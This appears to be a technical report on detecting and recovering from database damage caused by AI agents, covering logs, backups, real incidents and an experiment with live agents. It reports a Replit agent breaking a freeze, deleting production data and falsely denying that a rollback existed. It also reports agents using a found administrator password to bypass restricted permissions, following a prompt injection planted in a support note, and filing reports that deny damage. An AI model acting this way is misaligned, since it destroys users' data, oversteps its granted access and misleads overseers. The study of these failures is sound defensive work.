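Markers are good at catching commands that damage much of a table but nearly useless for catching those that damage only a few rows. If a command damages a tenth of the table, ten markers give a 65% chance of detection and twenty give 88%. If it damages a single row in 10,000, twenty markers give only a 0.2% chance.

Markers need some upkeep, because the application has to leave them out of its sales reports and deliveries. An agent asked to remove test data may also reasonably delete a marker, which causes a false alarm. A trigger can make the marker a preventive control as well. If the trigger raises an error when a command changes the marker, PostgreSQL cancels the whole command.

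For infrastructure, the equivalent check looks for configuration drift, a difference between the resources a team has declared and those that exist. A scheduled job can run `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode`, which exits with code 0 if nothing differs and code 2 if something does. This is most valuable for changes that break nothing at first, such as turning off deletion protection or shortening backup retention, which the company would otherwise discover only when it needed the protection. The job should use the approved configuration from a repository that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise, the agent could change both a resource and its declared configuration, leaving no difference to find.

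### Damage that breaks nothing

A dropped table causes errors the next time an application reads it, so customers will soon report the problem even if no alarm fires. Wrong values can go unnoticed for weeks because every query still succeeds.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut the price of 300 products by 10%. The agent sends the update, gets a timeout error and sends it again. The first attempt had worked, so a product that cost €100 now costs €81 instead of €90. The shop's pages load normally, the row counts are the same, and a marker row outside those 300 products is unchanged. An accountant may be the first to notice, when the month's profit is below forecast. By then most hold windows have ended, and thousands of genuine orders contain the wrong price.

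The statement log would contain both updates, but neither would look suspicious by itself. A comparison after the task would show that prices fell by 19% where the manager had asked for 10%. A standing rule could raise an alarm whenever a price falls by more than 15% in a day, but somebody has to think of that rule beforehand. Companies tend to detect outages much better than wrong values, because detecting an outage doesn't require such a rule.

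### Logs that the agent cannot alter

An agent with broad access can damage the log as well as the data, even when it isn't trying to hide anything. For example, an agent freeing up disk space may delete old log files because they are large. In PostgreSQL, superusers and accounts with a specific privilege can change `log_statement`, so an agent logged in as a superuser can turn off statement logging for its own session. The safest arrangement is to send every entry straight to storage in a separate cloud account, where the database server can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

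The log also has to identify the agent. If an application, two engineers and an agent all log in as `app`, the entry for a deletion doesn't show which of them made it. Giving the agent its own account separates its entries from the others, but the company also needs to know which task the agent was doing and who assigned it. PostgreSQL can include an application name in each entry, but the client sets that name, so an agent could omit it or reuse an old one. It is more reliable for the agent's harness to request a short-lived credential for each task and record who started the task. On AWS, the harness can put a task number in the name of the temporary session, and CloudTrail then includes that number with every request.

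Operators also need to be able to notice gaps in the log, because an hour without entries might mean either that the agent was idle or that the collector had crashed. To distinguish the two, they can schedule a job that writes a harmless entry every minute and have the monitoring system raise an alarm when an entry doesn't arrive.

Hash chaining makes later edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and finding a different text with the same value is practically impossible. For each new entry, the logging program joins the text to the previous hash and calculates a new one:

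`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)`

If someone changes entry 500 in a hash-chained log, its hash and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter but valid chain, so the program should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach. CloudTrail has a similar option that creates an hourly signed file containing the hashes of recent log files. Hash chaining protects only recorded entries, so it does not reveal a `DELETE` that the server never logged.

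### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app on Replit and posted about it daily on X. Replit's agent writes, tests and publishes apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin was enthusiastic at first, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he did not mind running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. He then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a test result.

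Lemkin had declared a freeze. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, his screenshots refer to an instruction in the project's `replit.md` file for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show him every proposal first. SaaStr adds that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze, but The Register connects the eleven warnings to the agent's creation of 4,000 fictional people. In either case, the agent still had write access to the production database.

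Lemkin wrote in a post dated 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that the agent had deleted that database at the end of the previous day. The database held real records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although the app itself was a demo.

*AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes him as saying that he "caught it when our batch processing failed", so no alarm had alerted him to the deletion. When he pressed the agent to explain, it replied that it had seen an apparently empty database, "panicked" and run `npm run db:push` without permission.

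This confession does not establish how the records were lost. Either the database was already empty, in which case the command cannot have removed them, or the agent had misread a query result. A timestamped statement log could have settled the order of events, but Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's messages and, as The Stack points out, not the full sequence.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Both claims were wrong. Soto (2025) had described the feature two months earlier in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, which hosted Replit's databases. A rollback restored code and data together, from a history that typically went back up to seven days. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. If he had believed the agent for another week, the history could have expired and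 the data would have been lost.

Lemkin called the agent's claim about recovery a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave the simpler explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The practical problem either way is that the user gets a confident statement about recovery from a program that has not checked. Lemkin later told Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, that he should have challenged what the agent said about the deletion.

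On 20 July Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised a refund, a postmortem and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had declared another freeze that day, and the agent broke it within seconds of his post on X complaining that Replit could not enforce them.

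Replit's release notes *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation. Replit has since removed the agent's ability to modify the production database, and the agent reads production data through a separate read-only copy. When a user publishes an app, Replit flags structural changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. A user who approves carelessly can still lose data. For example, if the user doesn't confirm that a column was renamed, Replit drops the old column and its contents.

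Replit's rollback has also changed since July 2025, so an agent that gave the answer that was correct then would mislead a user today. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring the production database requires a separate procedure.

Apart from missing documentation, a poorly chosen check can also make an agent's report wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. Afterwards, the agent checked the old folder, found it empty and took this as a sign of success. A count of the files in the new folder would have revealed the loss.

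These two cases show that an agent's report is not evidence of what it did, even when the report is a confession. Someone has to check it against the system itself, using an account and a query that the agent did not choose. Claims about recovery need the same check. Replit could already open an earlier version of an app and its database as a temporary preview, so Lemkin could have tested the agent's claim without changing anything. The two cases don't show how often agents misreport damage, but Kaya and colleagues measured that in their experiment.

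## Recovery from a completed change

Once nobody can cancel a deletion, an engineer has to rebuild the data from whatever survived, such as a snapshot, an older backup plus a log of later changes, or a saved script that reverses a specific command. Whether any of these exists often depends on a default setting.

### Snapshots

A snapshot preserves the contents of a disk or table at one moment. Creating one usually takes seconds because the system copies nothing at first. It keeps the old version of a block of data only when a program overwrites that block. The snapshot and the live data therefore share a disk until someone copies the snapshot elsewhere, and a command that destroys the disk before then destroys both.

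Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it truncates a table or drops a table or keyspace. According to AxonOps' *Cassandra Backup Procedures*, `TRUNCATE` snapshots are labelled `truncated` and `DROP TABLE` snapshots are labelled `dropped`. Dropping a keyspace produces a snapshot of every table in it. The `auto_snapshot` setting controls this behaviour and is on by default. A message in the 2013 mailing-list thread *Truncate behaviour* quotes the configuration file's comment on the setting, which warns administrators who turn it off that "you will lose data on truncation or drop".

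Creating these snapshots takes little time or disk space because Cassandra never modifies a data file after writing it, so a snapshot only has to give each file a second name in another folder. When Cassandra drops the table, it removes the first name and the contents stay on the disk. To undo a `TRUNCATE`, an engineer copies the files back into the table's folder on every server and has Cassandra load them. After a `DROP TABLE`, the engineer first has to recreate the table with the same columns.

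In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, restoring these snapshots reversed every loss the two commands caused. But Cassandra takes no snapshot before a `DELETE` or an `UPDATE`, so an agent that empties a table with `TRUNCATE` may do less lasting harm than one that deletes the rows individually.

### Change logs and point-in-time recovery

In point-in-time recovery, an engineer loads the latest backup and then replays the change log, the server's ordered record of every write, up to just before the harmful command.

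| Database | Change log | Default |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | Binary log | On |
| MariaDB | Binary log | Off |
| PostgreSQL | Write-ahead log | The server writes the log but does not archive it |

PostgreSQL always writes a log for crash recovery, but it soon recycles the files. To keep them, an administrator has to turn on archiving, which copies each finished file to other storage. Managed cloud databases usually do this automatically. A team that runs PostgreSQL on its own server and never turns archiving on can go back only to its last backup.

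Recovery by replaying a log also needs a starting copy of the data. Kaya and colleagues loaded their MySQL test data with logging off and purged the log before each trial, so replaying it could not restore the original rows. A production server can also lack its early log entries, because MySQL deletes binary log files after 30 days by default. The remaining files must cover every change since the latest backup.

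Suppose the online shop backs up its PostgreSQL database at 02:00 and archives the log. At 14:32 an agent runs a wrong `DELETE` that removes 4,000 genuine orders, and an employee notices at 14:50. An engineer loads the 02:00 backup onto a new server, adds an empty file named `recovery.signal` to start recovery, and enters two settings:

```
restore_command = 'cp /archive/%f %p'
recovery_target_time = '2026-10-05 14:31:59+00'
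```

The first setting lets the server fetch the archived log files, and the second makes it stop replaying them just before the deletion. The server then pauses, so the engineer can check that the orders are there before anyone writes to the copy. An engineer who knows the transaction number of the `DELETE` can use that instead of a time to also recover the writes made in the last second before the deletion.

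### Rewinding the database or merging the lost rows

The engineer now has a correct copy from 14:31:59, but customers have placed orders since then. Replacing the production database with the copy discards 18 minutes of good writes if the shop stops taking orders at 14:50, or 88 minutes if it stays open until the restore finishes at 16:00.

Alternatively, the engineer can leave production running, treat the restored database as a side copy, and move only the missing orders across. If the copied table is available under the name `recovered.orders`, the central step is short:

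```sql
INSERT INTO shop.orders
SELECT r.* FROM recovered.orders r
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM shop.orders o WHERE o.id = r.id);
```

| What survives | Rewinding everything | Merging from a side copy |
|---|---|---|
| The 02:00 backup only | Loses all writes from 02:00 to 14:50 | Loses changes to the deleted orders from 02:00 to 14:32, including any orders placed in that time |
| The backup and the change log | Loses all writes from 14:32 to 14:50 | Loses at most a second of changes to the deleted orders |

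Merging loses less data but takes more thought. The query above would also bring back an order that an employee rightly deleted at 14:40. If the database removed each order's items and invoices along with it, the engineer has to restore those tables too, in a sequence that satisfies the links between them. A trigger that emails a confirmation for every new order would send 4,000 emails unless someone turns it off first. Some customers may have noticed that their order was missing and placed it again.

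A wrong `UPDATE` is harder to repair than a wrong deletion because the rows still exist and people may have changed them since. For each row, the engineer needs to compare the value before the mistake, the value the agent wrote, and the current value. If the current value is still the agent's, the engineer can restore the old one. If it is different, someone has edited the row since, and a person may have to decide which value is right.

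In MySQL, an engineer can also replay the binary log up to the `DELETE`, skip that transaction, and replay the rest. This works well if the later changes do not depend on the deletion. If a new customer registered at 14:45 with a username that the deletion had freed, the replay stops with an error when it reaches that row. PostgreSQL's log records changes to the database's files rather than to individual rows, so an engineer cannot leave one transaction out of a replay.

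Merging is usually better when a command has damaged a few tables in a busy database. Rewinding makes more sense when the damage is widespread, or when the writes since the command are few or unreliable.

### Inverse and compensating actions

Restoring a backup is a slow way to reverse a small change. If an agent reduces the number of running copies of a web server from five to one, an engineer can set the number back to five. This is an inverse action, which restores the earlier state exactly. A compensating action only makes up for an effect, as a refund does for a wrong payment.

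An inverse needs information that the original command may destroy. After `DROP DATABASE`, no later command can reconstruct the tables' contents. Before each tool acts, *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) therefore has it save the information its inverse will need. The design is for groups of agents that work on the same live system at once, where one agent may have to undo a change that another has superseded.

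Every tool that changes something has three parts:

| Part | What it does | For `DROP DATABASE` |
|---|---|---|
| `prepare` | Saves everything the inverse will need | Dumps the structure and all rows |
| `exec` | Makes the change | Drops the database |
| `reverse` | Restores the earlier state | Recreates the database from the dump |

In CoAgent, agents can change the system only through tools written by a separate agent, which can read the system but not alter it. Before undoing a change, CoAgent reverses any later changes to the same object, starting with the most recent. It then undoes the original change and reapplies the later ones that should stay. Otherwise, restoring an old configuration file would also erase a colleague's later correction to it.

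Sending an email or making a payment cannot be undone, so CoAgent marks tools that do these things as unrecoverable. It refuses the call until every agent earlier in the planned order has committed its work, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. This prevents an agent from paying an invoice using a figure that another agent is about to correct. CoAgent does not check whether the payment itself is right, and this rule does not delay calls from an agent working alone.

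On 71 troubleshooting tasks in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, the tool-writing agent wrote 12 tools that make changes, and all 12 had an executable reverse script. That is encouraging, but a script can run without restoring everything, and a Kubernetes setting is much easier to save than a large database. A dump of several hundred gigabytes can take hours, and it will not contain anything customers write between `prepare` and `exec`.

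CoAgent also deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits. It can therefore undo a mistake found during the task, but the company still needs backups to correct an error found later, such as a wrong price that an accountant notices after a month.

Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would run migrations for an agent and back up the database immediately before each one. The backup could still exist after the task ends, and the agent would never have the database password.

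### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's identity cannot delete it. The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS removed both the data and the customers' own access to their recent backups. Cassandra's automatic snapshots are only partly protected from an agent. AxonOps' *Backup Procedures* states that they are stored in each server's data folder, and `nodetool clearsnapshot` removes them all. An agent with a shell on the server can run that command, but one with only a database login cannot.

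The simplest remedy, as with logs, is to keep backups in a separate cloud account that the agent cannot reach and where the copying job can add files but not delete them. A company can go further with write-once backups, which nobody can alter or delete until a set date. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes backups of this kind that even the account's administrator cannot remove. Snowflake sells the feature, but it is right that an agent needs broad permissions to do useful work and can therefore reach backups governed by the same roles.

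Amazon's storage service offers two kinds of lock. In "governance" mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file early, while in "compliance" mode nobody can. A write-once rule protects only copies that already exist. If an agent turns off the nightly backup job, the old copies remain but become increasingly out of date. If it deletes the encryption key, the copies remain but nobody can read them. Under a strict lock, a company that backs up the wrong data also has to store it until the lock expires, even if a customer has asked for its deletion.

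Permission to restore should be controlled as carefully as permission to delete, since restoring an old backup over the live database erases everything written since that backup. Vanlightly argues that agents may be unreliable at repairing their own mistakes, because the false belief that caused the damage also distorts the repair. When a user asked Gemini CLI to reverse its file moves, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. A person or a fixed script should run the restore, to a new server first.

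### Backups that last long enough

Backups also have to be kept for longer than it takes to detect a mistake. If a company keeps nightly backups for seven days and finds a wrong price after thirty, every backup it has contains the wrong price. It needs at least one backup from before the mistake and, for point-in-time recovery, an unbroken log from that backup onwards.

Old copies take up space, so administrators like to give them an expiry date. *CASSANDRA-16451*, a proposal for Apache Cassandra, would make automatic snapshots expire after a set period, when they are "no longer useful". As with a hold window, this period must be longer than it could plausibly take to detect a mistake. A common compromise is to keep daily copies for a few weeks and monthly copies for a year, which limits storage costs but makes recovery from older mistakes less precise.

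### GitLab's untested backups

A team can't be sure a backup works until it has restored data from it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) shows how several backup methods can fail at once without anyone noticing. No AI agent was involved in the incident. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair the link between the main database server and its standby. The engineer meant to empty the standby's data folder but ran the command on the main server, and stopped it a second or two after noticing the mistake. The command had already removed around 300 GB of data.

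GitLab had four procedures that might have helped.

| Method | Condition on the night |
|---|---|
| Daily database dump to Amazon's storage | No backups in the storage, because the dump program was too old for the database and stopped with an error |
| Daily disk snapshot for the staging environment | Worked, but the latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old |
| Disk snapshots by the cloud provider | Switched off for the database servers |
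| Copying every change to the standby | Had broken down, and engineers had already emptied the standby |

The dump program sent an email whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these messages because they lacked a required signature, so the engineers never learned of the failures. GitLab also did not archive its PostgreSQL log, which ruled out point-in-time recovery.

GitLab was lucky that an engineer had made an extra snapshot about six hours earlier, to test something in staging with fresh data. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the staging disks were slow. GitLab lost the database changes made since 17:20 UTC. It estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

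The snapshot process had removed all webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other systems about events, so that a test could not trigger them by accident. To recover them, engineers built a second database from the original snapshot, exported its webhooks table and imported it into production. They also raised the production database's ID counters by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse the IDs of lost ones.

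GitLab found that testing was lacking because nobody was responsible for it. It now restores its main databases to a new server every day, using point-in-time recovery, and runs queries to check the result. It also rehearses a disaster every quarter and compares its recovery with its RTO and RPO. A daily restore would have exposed the empty storage within a day. Timed rehearsals are also useful because a daily restore would not by itself have shown that a full recovery takes 18 hours.

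In the 2017 review, GitLab chose to focus on recovery and on making it clearer which server an engineer is using, "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands". It reasoned that a safer delete command prevents only one of many kinds of data loss, whereas a good backup helps with all of them. This is a strong argument for investing in recovery first, but GitLab was considering a few trained engineers, not agents.

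### Atlassian's two-week restore

In April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, needed up to two weeks to restore its customers' data even though it had backups. Engineers had wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites with a script, but the script contained the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's identifiers. The deletion interface accepted either kind without a warning. Atlassian says it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April. A colleague had reviewed which interface the script called and how, but had not checked the identifiers.

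Atlassian detected the incident quickly, confirming it at 08:17, 16 minutes after the last deletion. However, Atlassian (2022) reports that the outage lasted up to 14 days for some customers.

The delay arose because Atlassian had to restore only some customers' data. Information Age's *Atlassian back online after huge stuff up* explains that Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and had a routine for restoring one customer's data into a new environment, but no automated way to restore hundreds of customers into existing environments shared with others. Rolling back those shared environments would have erased the recent work of customers whose sites were still running, so Atlassian had to merge the backup data into them for each of the hundreds of affected customers.

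Before the incident, Atlassian would have passed a test that restored one customer. A restore test for an agent should therefore cover everything the agent's credential can delete at once. If an agent can delete 900 customers' data in half an hour, the company should know how long it takes to restore all 900.

As follow-up measures, Atlassian promised soft deletion across all its systems and automated restoration of many sites at once. By November 2022, it had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was planning a delay before a site's deletion became final.

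### The Supabase deletion of July 2026

A smaller incident ended with only a partial restore. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates it to 28 July 2026 and lists a Reddit post by the developer as the original report. In the post, the developer says that Claude Code wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The technical details below come from press and vendor accounts, which include no confirmation from Anthropic or from Supabase, which hosted the database.

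The developer had connected the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, directly to the production database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma replays the project's old migrations in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wipes at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

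*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how an agent destroyed a site's database, affecting all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of migrations, so two tables missing from that set disappeared. The agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault.

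Backups restored only part of the data. According to Antipov, the developer recovered more from copies that had survived elsewhere and had to rebuild parts of the site. GitLab similarly recreated some lost projects in 2017 from their separately stored code, but could not recover the discussions attached to them. Rebuilding from other sources works for content that exists elsewhere, such as a public description of a tool, but a user's review usually exists only in the database.

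### What a restore leaves behind

A restore reverts only what the backup contains. Kaya and colleagues tested recovery from a command that mistakenly creates an administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, the account remained after they restored a dump of the application's databases onto the same server, because these systems store accounts in a separate system database that the dump did not contain. With PostgreSQL, they restored the whole server from a physical backup, which also reverts the list of accounts. After restoring an application dump on MySQL, an engineer should therefore list all accounts and permissions and remove any that nobody approved.

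A restore changes only the database. If the online shop restores its database to 14:31:59, customers who ordered at 14:45 have still paid, and the payment company still has a record of the charge. Their confirmation emails refer to orders that no longer exist in the shop's system. An employee has to compare the payment company's records with the database and either re-enter or refund each missing order. If the restored database contains a queue of messages marked as unsent, the application may also resend emails that customers have already received.

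A refund does not make up for the time a customer went without the money. A wrong stock trade may cost more to reverse than it did to make. If an agent publishes customers' addresses or sends them to the wrong company, restoring a backup does not help, because the original data is still in the database. The company can replace an exposed password but not an exposed medical history.

A restore also does not make up for the time it takes. Most of GitLab's data and the Atlassian sites eventually came back, but GitLab's users could not work on the site for about 18 hours, and some of Atlassian's customers were without their project records for two weeks.

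## An experiment comparing permissions, filters and backups

An incident like the PocketOS deletion involves one mistake and one set of controls, so it cannot show how other controls would have performed. Kaya and colleagues, who built the restricted accounts and deny lists described earlier, tested the same mistakes against several controls and then tried to restore the data. They wanted to know whether the damage depends mostly on the model, a filter in front of the database, or the database itself.

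The researchers preregistered seven hypotheses, and the rules for judging them, on 8 October 2026, before collecting data. Both parts of the experiment use an invented online shop with production and staging data. Every 50th production record is marked as a protected row. After each trial, a program compares the database with its earlier state. A trial counts as a permanent loss if protected rows have disappeared, or changed in a way the task didn't call for, and the database's own recovery tools cannot restore them.

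### Scripted mistakes

In the first half of the study, scripts rather than a model ran a library of 22 mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One mistake, a delayed deletion, applied to none of the four. With a default account and no backup, the mistakes caused 53 permanent losses on the three databases that have user accounts. The table gives the share of these losses that the restricted account and the stronger deny list prevented.

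| Kind of mistake | Cases | Restricted account | Deny list | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mass delete | 12 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Mass update | 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Schema change | 9 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Drop under a found administrator password | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Staging cleanup run on production | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
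| Wiping everything | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wording that evades the deny list | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drop inside a transaction | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In total, the restricted accounts prevented 29 of the 53 losses, the deny list 38, and the two together 41. These totals depend on how many mistakes of each kind the researchers chose to write, so they aren't estimates of how often either control would work in a company. The individual rows are more useful, but several follow directly from the design. The restricted account has no right to change a table's structure, so it was bound to stop every schema change. The deny list rejects an `UPDATE` without a condition, and both mass updates in the library lacked one, so it was bound to stop them too.

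The row about a found password makes the deny list look more effective than it is. The list blocked the word `DROP` but did nothing about the stolen login, so a less conspicuous command under the same password would probably have got through. Permissions on the agent's own account can't help here either.

Twelve losses occurred with both controls in place, because the restricted account was allowed to run the commands and the deny list had no pattern that matched them. Six were mass deletes, three were cleanups meant for staging but run on production, and three used wording that the researchers knew would evade their deny list. Better patterns would catch some of these, but probably not the staging cleanups, because those commands are legitimate when run on staging.

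Kaya and colleagues also expected the four databases to differ in what they lost without a backup for at least 30% of the mistakes. The databases differed on only one of the 21 mistakes, a dropped table followed by `ROLLBACK`. None of them can undo the other 20 once the change has committed.

### Restoring the data after scripted mistakes

The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. This was a physical backup with an archived change log for PostgreSQL, a dump with the binary log for MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the database file for SQLite.

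| Database | Permanent losses without a backup | Permanent losses with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 mistakes | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 mistakes | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 mistakes | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 mistakes | None |

Backups therefore undid all the mistakes that both the permissions and the filter had failed to stop, including the staging cleanup. Restoring from a backup has an advantage over a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising a command as harmful.

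Even so, Kaya and colleagues describe this result as a check that the documented recipes work, not as an estimate of how often recovery succeeds. The test program took each backup immediately after loading the data, nobody wrote anything between the backup and the mistake, and the restore began at once. Under those conditions, a backup can fail only if the recipe is wrong. GitLab's backups failed for reasons that this test could not reveal. The SQLite copy would also have done worse in production because it has no change log, so a restore loses every write made after the copy.

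The study provides little evidence about late detection. The researchers repeated the restores after ten minutes and got the same results. They skipped the planned tests at 30 minutes and 24 hours because none of the four databases has an undo that expires, although old backups and logs do expire in a real company.

### Live agents

The second half of the study replaces the scripts with live agents, in 9,468 trials on nine databases. Most of the trials used one of four small models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. These have 8 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. All the trials ran on one laptop.

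Each agent had three tools, which let it send statements to the database, list the tables and submit a final report. It had 15 turns and ten minutes to finish. Four of the twelve core tasks were simple reads and changes that served as controls. The other eight each contained a hazard that the prompt did not mention. For example, one asked the agent to clear out staging, and another asked it to free disk space as quickly as possible. A third asked for a summary of recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order and keep quiet about it.

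The researchers ran these tasks with the default account and again with the restricted one, but without any of the backups from the first half. The experiment therefore never tested a live agent on a database with a proper backup, and only features enabled by default could save the data. The table below counts the trials that ended in permanent loss. Each cell covers 432 trials, except ClickHouse with the default account, which covers 431.

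| Database | All protected rows, default account | All protected rows, restricted account | Original rows only, default account | Original rows only, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
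| SQLite | 67 | No user accounts | 27 | No user accounts |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

### Two ways of counting a loss

On PostgreSQL, the restricted account cut losses from 59 trials to 22 by the first measure, which the researchers had preregistered, and made no difference by the second. The results differ because the production database held a full copy of the orders, `orders_backup`, alongside the originals, and only the first measure counts rows in this copy as protected.

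Of the 392 losses with default accounts, 215 affected only the backup copy. In 154 of these, the prompt listed the tables the application used and told the agent to remove everything else. The list omitted the backup, so dropping it was a literal reading of the request. In the other 61, the agent dropped the copy as an easy way to free disk space. A restricted account prevents this on PostgreSQL because it cannot drop tables.

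The second measure is closer to what most people mean by losing data, since the original orders survive when only the copy disappears. Kaya and colleagues added it after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered test. Its result is still plausible because the restricted account could delete and overwrite rows, and most of the original rows on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse disappeared through such commands. On PostgreSQL, 11 of the 21 losses came from the instruction hidden in the support note, with both accounts.

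Losing the copy also does harm, because a company with no other backup won't be able to undo the next mistake. But a company that keeps its backups where the agent can't reach them should expect a restricted account to help much less than the first measure suggests.

Restrictions protected original rows best on Kafka and Valkey, a database that keeps keys and values in memory. On these systems, the restricted account lacked permission for nearly all of the operations that had caused the losses. The experiment's layout partly explains the size of the effect on Valkey. Every Valkey connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put production. In 23 trials, an agent tried to empty staging with `FLUSHDB` but emptied production because it had not switched databases. In another 15, the agent used `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database regardless of layout.

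Restricting the accounts interfered little with ordinary work. Success on the control tasks fell by at most nine percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The results for Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey provide little evidence about this effect, because the models completed only 8% to 26% of the control tasks there even with full permissions. The models often sent SQL to systems that do not accept it. They still destroyed data, because emptying a database takes less skill than changing one record in it.

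Agents always obeyed one instruction, a code freeze. None of them changed anything in the 612 trials of the task that announced it. However, the task asked only for the number of cancelled orders, so the agents had no reason to change anything. Lemkin's agent on Replit, by contrast, was in the middle of building an app when it broke his freeze.

### Cassandra's losses before and after recovery

With the default account, agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra in 62 of 432 trials, slightly more often than on PostgreSQL. The researchers recovered all of these rows from Cassandra's automatic snapshots. Losses on ClickHouse fell from 68, the most of any database, to 17, mainly because `UNDROP TABLE` restored dropped tables. These two databases therefore had the fewest permanent losses, although agents had been no more careful with them.

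This is the study's best evidence for recovery with live agents, because the Cassandra agents in these trials had full permissions and neither filter. It has two weaknesses. First, Kaya and colleagues ran the recovery test after seeing the first results and finding that the original program had not attempted any recovery in the live trials. They reset the database, replayed the agent's successful statements, confirmed that the damage matched the record, and then restored the data. Second, they restored the data within seconds of the replayed mistake. Many of those recoveries would have failed under ClickHouse's eight-minute hold if a person had needed to notice the problem first. The delay matters less for Cassandra because its snapshots do not expire by default.

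The second weakness is that agents on Cassandra happened to choose commands that trigger a snapshot, truncating tables about as often as they dropped them. The one permanent loss, with the restricted account, came from an `UPDATE`, which doesn't trigger a snapshot. Agents on Cassandra also read the malicious support note in only 9 of 72 trials, compared with 51 of 72 on PostgreSQL. If they had read and followed it as often as agents on PostgreSQL did, Cassandra would probably have lost orders to `DELETE` and had no snapshot to restore them from.

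### What agents did after a refusal

When the server rejected a command from a restricted account, some agents looked for another way to do the same thing. In 6 of 36 PostgreSQL trials and 8 of 36 MySQL trials of the disk-space task, agents removed rows with `DELETE` after the server had rejected `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`. This was a sensible next step for the agents, since the prompt had asked for space and the database allowed the deletion.

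Other agents tried to use a different account. The researchers had stored an administrator's name and password in a production table and designed one task to test whether a blocked agent would use them. No agent found the password in that task's 288 trials, but in 127 of them the agent guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the databases rejected every attempt.

The password did turn up in other tasks. Agents received output containing it in 106 of the 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, and used it in 24 of those. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials where it appeared, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. It appeared in only two trials with the other two models, and neither model used it.

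Eighteen of the 24 uses came in a task that asked for a schema change the restricted account could not make. The agent did what the user wanted, but with a permission nobody had given it. This is less alarming than an agent deleting data on its own initiative, but it defeats the purpose of the restriction. Two of the other six uses caused permanent loss. In one, an agent dropped a whole MongoDB database, and in the other, an agent deleted the backup copy on OpenSearch.

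An administrator who tightens an agent's permissions should therefore give it a permitted way to ask for changes it cannot make. Otherwise, even a legitimate request may lead the agent to look for a password.

### Reports after damage

Agents damaged something in 739 trials with the four main models. In 149 of these, about one in five, the agent left no usable account of the damage. In 123 of the 149, it submitted no report, almost always because it had used up its 15 turns. In the other 26, its report missed or denied the damage.

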